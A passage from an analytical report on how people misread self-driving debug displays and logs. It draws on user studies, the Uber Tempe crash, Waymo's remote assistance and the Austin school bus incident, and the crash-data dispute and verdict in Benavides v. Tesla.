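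In the R5 studies, the drives shown on the screen also controlled the robot. A learned driving system has no short list of goals to display, and its planner may not use the objects shown on the screen, so a person could read every box correctly and still be wrong about why the car braked. We cannot tell from the R5 studies how often people would make that mistake. Most adults know how traffic behaves, but few know what to expect from a small tracked robot in a pen. Familiarity with traffic could help people recognise what a driving display shows, but it could also make them too sure they know why the car acted as it did.

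Another weakness is that only one researcher marked the answers, so we don't know whether other people would agree about what counted as "partially accurate". Hiding the groups from that researcher did protect against favouritism. A bigger limitation for oversight is that participants explained behaviour they had already seen. They did not have to predict R5's next move or notice a fault, as an overseer must.

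### What people look for in a car's display

In *I Drive — You Trust*, Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019) studied an automated car that does something its passengers don't expect. They first interviewed eight experts, who described how such a car works in terms of perception, deliberation and action, much like the chain from sensor to steering wheel described earlier. The experts thought a picture of the car's surroundings would be enough for most users, and one said trajectory planning was too complex for them.

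The researchers then put 16 people in a driving simulator and had them count the people in a video. In one scene the car slowed in a forest because a deer was behind a tree. In the other it stopped at a green light because data from the cloud indicated that an emergency vehicle might cross. After each scene the participants said what had happened. They then saw a picture of the scene made of nine kinds of element, removed the ones they didn't need, and answered again.

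Detected objects and their predicted movements were the most important elements for understanding a scene. Participants chose the sensor symbols least often, and the researchers suspect that the symbols were hard to interpret. An engineer would miss them because they showed where the car got its information. In the Tempe log, it mattered that the first contact came from radar alone. At the green light, the source was the only clue that the car was relying on a report from elsewhere, which might have been wrong. People may therefore need the symbols to question the car's interpretation, even if they find other elements more useful for following the scene.

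The participants' answers, measured on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, improved significantly after they saw the picture. But the study had no comparison group, and the picture of the forest included the deer, so some of the improvement came from seeing the answer. The participants also had unlimited time and never had to take over the driving.

The untrained observers described automated cars better than the experts might have expected. Between them, they mentioned sensors, algorithms, navigation and even trajectory planning, but they misjudged what these parts could achieve. One said the car "is able to foresee dangers", and others expected it to explain what it was doing. *I Drive — You Trust* treats both as differences from the experts' model, and the first would be a dangerous belief for a safety operator.

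People may understand a display better when they have something to compare it with. In *SHRIMP* (2026), participants gave a household robot tasks such as setting a table. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit its step-by-step plan than when they saw no plan, and 19 of them said that seeing the steps helped them understand it. Some used the steps to find where the robot's plan differed from what they had asked for. These results are self-reported, and being able to edit the plan may have raised the ratings. Comparing the plan with the request makes sense for a person who gave the instruction, but a visitor watching R5 had given no instruction, and neither has a juror watching a replay.

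### Whether technical education is enough

Testing data scientists can help show whether people misread displays simply because they know little about technology. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested them on two widely used tools that chart how much each input to a machine-learning model contributes to its predictions. The model used census data, such as age and education, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. All 197 survey participants had some experience of machine learning and could consult a tutorial.

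Very few participants could explain what the charts measured. Only 5.6 percent correctly described the score axis on the charts that explained a single prediction, and only 1.9 percent did so for the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many mistook the score for the model's prediction. Participants who had used machine learning for longer did better on multiple-choice questions and were more reluctant to put the model to use. But experience did not always help. One person with two months' experience noticed a suspicious spike in the chart for age, while another with four years saw no warning signs in charts that the researchers had deliberately scrambled.

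A test with robots gave a similar result. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check the rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game, which meant avoiding the opponents and bringing a flag home. The rules appeared as logical formulas, indented English or a decision tree. Participants practised with feedback beforehand and earned money for correct answers, but they answered only 45 percent correctly on average.

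Participants who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such rules, did somewhat better. The correlation between familiarity and score was a modest 0.28, and the 13 most familiar participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in this field mostly write rules and have little practice in looking for ways that rules can fail. They suggest that training in auditing might help more. They also describe earlier experiments by Vinter, in which short courses helped computer scientists read a formal notation but not interpret it correctly. Years of experience best predicted correct interpretation. A short course on Dreamview could easily have the same limits, so that operators learn to name every mark on the display but not to recognize when there is cause for concern.

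In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease. They asked separately about information that each explanation contained and information that it left out, which most tests combine. Participants with a technical background scored 2.74 out of 4 on the questions about included information, compared with 2.46 for the rest, but there was no significant difference on the questions about omitted information. Participants with more years of education scored slightly higher on both.

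Some studies suggest that knowledge can even make people overconfident. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of managers using software that recommends job candidates, those who knew most about AI were more likely to feel that explanations helped them, but their measured understanding was lower. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), an overview, describes a test of software that builds machine-learning models automatically. Of the 36 participants, who had varied backgrounds, only the machine-learning experts gained a better understanding of how the system learned. The overview also warns that user studies of explanations often produce conflicting results.

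General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough to understand these displays either. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) tested explanations of an autonomous vehicle's decisions. Its participants could answer many general questions about how AI works but struggled with technical ones.

These studies make it unlikely that a science degree or a job in software is enough to read an unfamiliar debug display. They don't show that training is useless, because most of them tested general background. An engineer who reads Dreamview well has usually spent months working with that system and seeing it fail, and none of the studies measured how much that kind of experience helps with a driving display.

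### Recurring errors

People invent explanations for what a display leaves out, as the R5 viewers did with the bucket. Kaur and colleagues tested this in a smaller study of 11 data scientists. They changed the age to 38 in a tenth of the records of high earners, which produced a sharp peak at 38 in the chart. Only four participants questioned it. One participant said they did not know why 38 should matter so much, but decided that the chart "makes sense". In the survey, the researchers gave some people charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicion about it, and on average they still thought it was ready for use. One wrote a reasonable explanation of why the mislabeled inputs would lead to a high income.

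Untrained observers also read answers from displays that do not contain them. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, one explanation was a chart showing how a prediction would change with two of a patient's measurements. Participants answered 85 percent of the questions about its content correctly, but many concluded that these two measurements were the most important, although the chart did not show which measurements mattered most. Across all four types of explanation, no more than 39 percent recognised that the information was missing. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. For two types of explanation, those who invented an answer were more confident than those who recognised that the display did not contain one.

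The explanations in that study were accurate, but the ones people found easiest were among the most misleading. A tidy box around a pedestrian can mislead viewers in the same way. It shows that the software has detected someone, and viewers conclude that the car will stop.

Readers also overestimate the machine. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) found unwarranted faith in numbers among people both with and without a background in AI. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), which covered an early version of the study, participants imagined being stuck under a protective dome on another planet and depending on a remote depot for food, and some of the explanations they saw were numerical. People without an AI background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence even when they could not understand them. Lahaye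 (2024), in *Explainable AI*, quotes one participant who considered a robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible. People with an AI background thought the numbers would help them diagnose faults, even when it was unclear what the numbers meant. The side panels of a debug display are full of such numbers, so engineers from other fields may be as easily impressed as the public.

The most worrying error for oversight is to assume a system is safe because no problem is visible. In the capture-the-flag experiment, half the sets of rules were valid and half were not, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants averaged less than that. They did well on the valid sets but were usually wrong about sets that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, without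 searching for a losing one. The researchers also reanalysed another team's data on people trained in a similar notation, and again found signs that mismatches were harder to recognise than matches.

The evidence for this error on driving displays is indirect, since none of these experiments showed people a display that left out a pedestrian who was on the street. But checking a set of rules is like watching a car in one important way: the reader has to think of a failure that nobody has pointed out. The R5 viewers didn't have to do this, and neither did Wiegand and colleagues' participants, who always received a correct explanation.

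Wrong explanations probably do the most harm to people who know least about the subject. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified birds with help from an AI system that sometimes gave incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. A bird expert can look at the beak and reject the explanation. An observer needs another source of information about the street, and enough time to compare the two, to reject a debug display in the same way.

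## Safety operators and remote assistants who must act on a display

The overseer of a moving car must notice that something has changed, look in the right place, interpret what they see, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot early enough for the car to respond before it reaches the hazard. Participants in the display experiments mostly had no such time limit, and they still misread a good deal.

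### Working out a time budget

About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car alerted the operator that the self-driving software was disengaging. According to the NTSB, she took manual control three seconds later. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car travels about 60 metres in that time. A driver braking at 7 metres per second squared then needs about 29 metres to stop. (The earlier figure of 42 metres allowed for the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up, which doesn't apply to a driver's foot.) The total is about 89 metres, which the car covers in 4.4 seconds at full speed. A person who takes three seconds to respond therefore needs a clear signal at least 4.4 seconds before the car would otherwise hit something.

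The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, apparently with 1.2 seconds to spare, but none of the log entries from those 1.2 seconds placed her in the car's path, so a debug display of them would have given the operator no reason to brake. The software began to alternate between labels for her 3.8 seconds before impact. If an expert had recognised this as a warning, also taken three seconds to respond, and only braked, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 mph instead of 39.

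The three-second figure comes from a single response by one person, who may have had no reason to hurry. But that person had very little to interpret, because the alert had only one meaning. Someone who has to look down at a screen, work out why a label keeps changing and look up again would probably take longer.

Looking at the road can be quicker than reading a display. In-car video examined by the NTSB shows the operator looking up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, so about 1.7 seconds passed between looking up and braking. To stop in time, someone who responded that quickly would have had to see the woman about 3.1 seconds before impact, from 62 metres away. This estimate is rough because the collision may have affected when the operator braked, but it supports looking through the windscreen rather than at a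 display to spot people in the road.

### The operator's job in Tempe

Uber had mounted a tablet on the centre console, over the Volvo's own screen. While the car was moving, the tablet showed a navigation view and let the operator tag three kinds of event for the engineers: something of interest outside (the NTSB's example is a stopped school bus), an unusual action by the car, or a problem with the equipment inside it. Each tag took one or two taps. The operator tagged the disengagement 19 minutes before the crash and switched the software back on shortly afterwards. She did not use the tablet again, and it showed nothing that needed her input.

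The tablet was mainly for reporting problems. It did not show what the software had detected, so the operator had no complicated debug display to misread, but she also could not see that the software was failing to identify the pedestrian. Uber relied on her to watch the road. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a rule that operators keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake at all times.

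Uber trained its operators for three weeks, on a test track and on public roads. The Tempe operator passed the course in July 2017. The course covered erratic drivers, cyclists, animals and jaywalkers, although Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks. The NTSB's description of the course mentions no lessons on how the software classified objects or predicted their paths, but operators did attend a daily briefing on testing and software upgrades. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended more training to improve operators' knowledge of the self-driving system, and a formal process for approving and testing changes to the operator's display before they reached the whole fleet.

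When the operator joined, Uber's test cars carried two people. The one in the driver's seat watched the car's driving and took over when necessary. The co-pilot looked for abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations centre. In the autumn of 2017, Uber decided to phase out the co-pilot, and this operator began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. The NTSB's account gives no reason for the change. A co-pilot could have noticed that the operator was looking at a phone.

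The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The trade newspaper Transport Topics reports that she was watching a video and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and lasted five seconds, through almost all of the label changes in the log. Better graphics on the tablet could not have helped her, because she was looking at neither the tablet nor the road.

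An audible warning might have helped, but the Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off while Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the Volvo's radar and Uber's radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB criticised Uber for switching off these functions without fully replacing them.

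The human-factors consultant Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to naming the operator as the probable cause of the crash. He argues that 72 routine trips around the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that a term like "automation complacency" places the fault in the person's mind. NTSB records support part of his argument, since the operator had driven the route 73 times and spent 152 hours in autonomous mode. But repetition explains drifting attention better than it explains watching a video, which Uber prohibited and could punish with dismissal.

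The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, also pointed to Uber, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of company decisions, as quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. Uber later addressed the vigilance problem by putting two people in every test car, limiting time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and two hours without a break, and installing real-time monitoring for distraction.

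### What companies disclose about remote assistants

A remote assistant often has more time than a safety operator, because the car has usually stopped or slowed down before it requests help. But the assistant cannot look out of the windscreen and knows only what the interface shows about the street.

Much of the public information about this work comes from a US Senate inquiry in February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies. The table summarises their replies, including one from the self-driving truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Of the seven, only Tesla lets its remote assistants drive a vehicle, and only as a last resort.

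| Company | Where assistants work | Training | What they see or can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and assessments | Give information or advice; no description of the screen |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Multi-day bootcamp, simulation and certification, then supervised work with live vehicles | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour |
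| Motional | Nevada | About 60 days, including closed-course practice and supervised work | See outside cameras and sensors, and the car's proposed plan |
| Nuro | United States | A structured qualification programme, with no details | Give "limited, structured input" |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, then simulated cases | Give advice and commands; if all else fails, drive at up to 10 mph |
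| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Certification for each type of request, with retraining every six months | Use different tools for different requests, from checking the cabin to suggesting a path |
| Zoox | United States | Training that follows California's rules, and more when the tools change | See and hear what the software does, and see what it intends to do |

Zoox's screen sounds most like a debug display because it includes the car's intended actions. Motional's assistants also see a plan, which they can approve or replace. A proposed plan saves time, but it may encourage an assistant to look for reasons to agree, much as the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment seemed to stop looking once they found one winning plan.

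These assistants are trained. Waymo's training includes lectures on what its self-driving system can do and simulations that replay real events. But none of the companies describes testing whether its assistants can recognise when the car's representation of a scene is wrong. An assistant could handle routine requests quickly and accurately without this skill.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo says they don't watch the cars continuously, which would take far more people. Instead, a car sends a request to whoever is free and certified to answer it, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. The fleet provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, which works out to less than two minutes of assistants' time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests.

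We cannot tell how much of that time assistants spend answering. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that every company refused to disclose how often its assistants intervene. Waymo says that the number of requests would reveal little about its cars' performance, because the cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant replies. If so, it would be more useful to know how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did. The senator also asked for that figure, and Waymo treated both as confidential.

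Markey's office also criticised delays in the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. When the car is stationary, a delay of 250 milliseconds matters much less than the several seconds an assistant may need to understand the scene.

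How companies measure performance may matter more. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long it takes to resolve a request. Speed matters because a robotaxi waiting for an answer may be blocking a lane. But answering "yes" or "no" takes less time than asking a supervisor, so an assistant under time pressure has a reason to guess. Waymo immediately decertifies assistants for mistakes, which discourages guessing, at least when the company discovers the mistake.

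### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped, as Texas law requires. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says it was the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

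The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same, but nobody was hurt.

To answer the car's question, the assistant had to decide both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. Someone who saw the bus clearly but could not make out the lights might have answered "No", and so might someone who had not recognised the bus at all. The car received the same answer in both cases, although the first assistant would have had good reason to keep it waiting.

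The question also did not show how confident the software was. Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, so an assistant cannot tell from the request alone whether the software's confidence is very high or very low. An assistant who knew that the car had stopped because the software rated a school bus as very likely would have had a reason to look again. The NTSB does not say whether the interface showed this information.

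A mistaken "no" could have led the car to hit a child, while a mistaken "yes" would only have delayed it briefly. A yes-or-no prompt doesn't account for this difference unless the procedure requires the assistant to answer "yes" when in doubt, or requires more than one person's answer before the car moves. An "unsure" button might help, but perhaps only a little, because people in the study by Xuan and colleagues seldom chose "cannot infer" even though it was often the right answer.

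The preliminary report does not state what the assistant saw. It could have been live video, a short clip or a still image. A flashing lamp is dark for part of each cycle, so a still could show it unlit. The three cars that passed between the bus and the Waymo car may have briefly blocked the cameras. The assistant may also have had a clear view of a yellow bus with its lights flashing and pressed the wrong button. In early September 2026, the preliminary report was still the NTSB's latest account, and it gave no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

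### Human error, or interface and procedure

The simplest explanation is that the assistant made a mistake. Markey's office comes closest to this view when it says that the car relied on incorrect information from an assistant, and asks whether that person held a US driver's licence. A missing licence seems unlikely to explain the mistake, since the assistant was in Michigan and the office's complaint about foreign licences concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The office also asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. That seems unlikely too, because the stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it passed, so a picture from a second or two earlier should also have shown them out.

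Its third question, why the car followed unsafe advice, concerns the system instead. All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. This is believable for some kinds of advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could check the suggestion against its own sensors. In Austin, the car had requested a fact that it would otherwise have had to determine itself, so it had less to check the answer against. The software could have given the car's own detection of the bus more weight than the "No", but the NTSB does not explain how it combined the two.

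Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, looks at the company's procedures. Writing before the assistant's answer became public, he was concerned that Waymo kept operating after repeated violations. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and it refused. If it had agreed, the assistant would never have received the question. Waymo also chose not to put safety drivers in the cars. It had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, but the incidents continued.

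School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* counts at least 19 Austin incidents. A single wrong answer cannot account for all of them, and the NTSB does not say whether remote assistants took part in the others. The incidents are good evidence of a wider problem with how Waymo's cars handled school buses, but weaker evidence about the 12 January incident, in which the car had stopped correctly before it requested help.

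Both explanations can be true, since an assistant can be careless while using an interface that makes careless answers likely. Investigators could test how much the interface contributed by showing the same images and prompt to other trained assistants, without telling them the outcome. If nearly all of them answered "yes", this assistant's mistake would look like an individual lapse. If many answered "no", replacing the assistant would not remove the cause. Aurora describes a similar process in its reply, in which investigating an assistant's error can lead to changes in tools or procedures. Waymo mentions decertification and remedial training for the assistant in its reply, but not a comparable review of the prompt.

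Waymo sent that reply on 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident. Senator Markey had asked every company to describe crashes, disengagements and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, citing confidentiality. The NTSB published the assistant's answer on 3 March. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has since urged federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

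## Displays and logs as evidence after a crash

After a crash, investigators have more than two seconds to read a display. They can pause a replay, rewind it, and ask an expert what a mark means. But they have only the data that survived and reached them, and most of it comes from the company whose product they are investigating. The table shows how a log gets from the car to the courtroom.

| Link | What happens | Who usually controls it | How it can break |
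|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The car's computers save sensor data and parts of the internal state | The manufacturer, when it designs the car | The software never saved the detail that mattered, or saved it too rarely |
| Upload | The car sends the data over a mobile network | The manufacturer | The crash damages the equipment, or the signal fails |
| Retention | Somebody keeps the copy in the car and the copy on the server | The manufacturer for the server; the owner, insurer or police for the car | Software deletes a copy, or an insurer scraps the car |
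| Extraction | A specialist copies the data from the car's chips or finds it on the server | Whoever holds the car or the server | Switching on the computer overwrites data, or a search misses the file |
| Decoding | Software turns the stored bytes into named quantities with units | The manufacturer, which knows the format | Outsiders lack the format or misread it |
| Replay | Somebody makes a picture or video from the data | Whoever makes the video, which may be one side in a lawsuit | The maker leaves out a layer or chooses a misleading symbol |
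| Interpretation | Experts and lawyers explain the result | Each side, and finally the jury | Viewers mistake a plan for an action, or a detection for a decision |

Crash evidence can be lost for ordinary reasons. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson warns Tesla owners that their insurer will probably write off the car after a serious crash, and advises them to ask the insurer to hold it until they know what happened. In the first federal jury trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the missing evidence turned up in the wrecked car, where few people would think to look for data.

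### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. McGee settled with the victims' side separately.

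The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what normally happens to a Tesla's data after a crash. The car's computer gathers the relevant data into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to the company. Tesla's system then unpacks the file and distributes the contents across its servers. Staff can search for it by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer or by a trip number. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video", a replay that shows what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding.

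McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcript. Tesla's server confirmed that it had received the file, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, leaving Tesla with the only ordinary one. Unlinking marks the storage space as free for reuse but doesn't erase the data, so a hidden copy stayed in the wrecked car and would remain there until something overwrote it.

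Corporal David Riso, who was investigating the death for the Florida Highway Patrol, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena to get the data. The lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to write in it. Tesla then gave Riso call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but no snapshot.

In June 2019 Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, one that ran the car's central screen and one that ran Autopilot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a technician plugged the screen's computer into another Tesla, copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Records showed that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data that day, and Tesla withdrew his account.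 Starting that computer sets off automatic processes, possibly including a software update, that can overwrite a file marked for deletion. A police officer watching the procedure, as Riso did, cannot see this happen.

Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward cameras and some diagnostic logs. It found no snapshot when it searched for the car's two identity numbers, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol.

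Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. The plaintiffs had hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas, and he strongly objected. Both sides eventually agreed to let him use a forensic copy, which copies all of the memory, including the space marked as free. In October 2024, he found the deleted data within minutes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash. Tesla later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

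The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In April 2025 she refused both requests. She found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy it, and called its conduct a "negligent failure". She also found that the plaintiffs could still prepare properly, because they had the data three months before trial. But she ordered Tesla to pay all the plaintiffs' reasonable costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees, for producing, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video.

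Electrek calls the episode a cover-up, which goes further than the judge did, but there is still some reason for suspicion. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a Tesla software engineer and manager that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database. This is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that Tesla had the data throughout, unless the deletion removed the index entries and left the files. That would also explain why the searches failed, but it is only an inference, and it would not show why anybody deleted the entries. The judge also ruled before Riso testified at the trial, although the plaintiffs had already told her that Tesla had steered him away from the snapshot.

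If Benavides Leon's family had not found someone who could read the chip, the result would have been the same for them whether the search was careless or dishonest. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and he doubts he could extract it from a car that crashed the same way today.

### One video and two readings

Over the next few days the hacker used the recovered data to make an augmented video, which the jury watched. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away. It also shows the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe, past the signs and reflectors that marked the end of the road.

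Neither Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, nor Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, disputed what the car had detected. Smith said the video showed that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Schreiber said it showed the car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending.

At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet every second, so the car was about 1.9 seconds away from the vehicle when it detected it, and about 1.3 seconds away from the pedestrian. The Tempe operator took roughly 1.7 seconds to brake after looking up. If an alarm had sounded when the car detected the vehicle, and McGee had responded as quickly, he would have touched the brake with about 15 feet to go, and the alarm would have made almost no difference. If it had sounded when the car detected the pedestrian, at 116 feet, the same response time would have been too long for him to brake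 before impact.

Schreiber's reading therefore holds only if the car could have given a warning earlier. The plaintiffs claimed that it could, because the logs would show that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, at least 3.8 seconds before impact. A driver who took 1.7 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would need about 335 feet to stop from 62 mph, so a warning at 350 feet might just have been enough. With the three-second response from Tempe, it would not have been. But a radar echo logged at 350 feet does not mean that the software had recognised a vehicle by then, let alone one it was about to hit.

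The detection distances don't support Smith's argument much either, because the distance at which software detects a vehicle is a poor guide to when a person could have seen it. If McGee could first have seen the danger at 170 feet, even an alert driver could not have stopped. But an attentive driver would probably have noticed the stop sign before the intersection, and the signs and reflectors at the end of the road, much sooner. According to Tesla, McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Smith was probably right that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, but the boxes on the video don't prove it. The camera footage underneath them is better evidence, though at night a camera may show more or less than a driver can see.

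An automatic system can also brake sooner than a person. By the same calculation, firm braking from 170 feet would have cut the speed at impact to about 15 mph, and from 116 feet to about 37 mph. The car did not brake. Tesla said its emergency braking responded only to hazards in the car's own lane, and that its cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, argues that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for phantom threats and risk being hit from behind. Uber had a similar reason for its one-second delay in Tempe. A replay can show that the car detected the Tahoe and did not brake, but the jury had to decide whether a reasonable design would have braked.

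### What the words and lines on the video meant

The two sides also disagreed about whether the car had warned McGee. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before impact. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* states that Autopilot never alerted the driver as it sped towards the collision. The alerts Tesla describes were instructions for McGee to put his hands on the wheel and watch the road, and a notice that cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the accelerator. As described, none was about the Tahoe or the end of the road. Electrek reports that the logs contain no "Take Over Immediately" alert, although the car could give one. A juror who heard that the car had "warned" its driver could easily have thought it had alerted him to the hazard ahead or to the need to take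 over.

The phrase "Autopilot engaged" also needs explaining. The judge, quoted in CleanTechnica (2025), found it undisputed that Autopilot was on "to some degree" as the car approached the intersection. McGee had pressed the accelerator to exceed the cruise control's 45 mph limit, and the parties disagreed about whether that temporarily disabled Autopilot's control of the car's speed. An "on" symbol in a replay would have been accurate, but many viewers would have taken it to mean that the car was doing all the driving. Before the trial, Tesla said in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot.

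McGee seems to have had his own wrong idea of what "on" meant. He testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The judge gave this as one reason McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible.

The path through the Tahoe was probably the most striking thing on the screen. It looked as if the car had detected two people and chosen to drive into them. An engineer would want to know how the software had computed the line. The planner may have checked the path against every detected object, or it may have only extended the path from the lane markings behind the car. These would point to different faults but could look identical in a video.

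The hacker's work had made the data available, and experts could explain the symbols to the jury, but the reason for the car's behaviour was still unknown. The car had correctly detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable space. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety who testified for the plaintiffs, said she did not know why it would ignore such an obvious danger.

The log evidence that helped the plaintiffs most may have been the car's map data, which a street scene does not show. Electrek reports that the data marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone" (Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that steers). Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, testified that the car had this information but neither switched Autopilot off nor gave a warning. Unlike the argument from the detections, this one does not depend on the last two seconds. It supports the plaintiffs'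 claim that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, but it cannot show that McGee would have driven more carefully without Autopilot.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury put the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

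We cannot tell from the verdict which reading of the video the jury preferred. The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. A juror could have blamed Tesla for the missing driver camera while agreeing with Smith about everything on the video.

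The snapshot's disappearance may also have influenced the jury, regardless of what the snapshot contained. Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data, and that the judge let the plaintiffs argue in closing that this handling showed consciousness of guilt, although she had ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages. Cummings told the press that she thought the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. She was not in the jury room, but her guess is plausible. Lost data can make jurors suspicious of a company even when the data, once found, partly supports its case. Smith told the jury that the snapshot was "an amazingly helpful piece of information" for Tesla.

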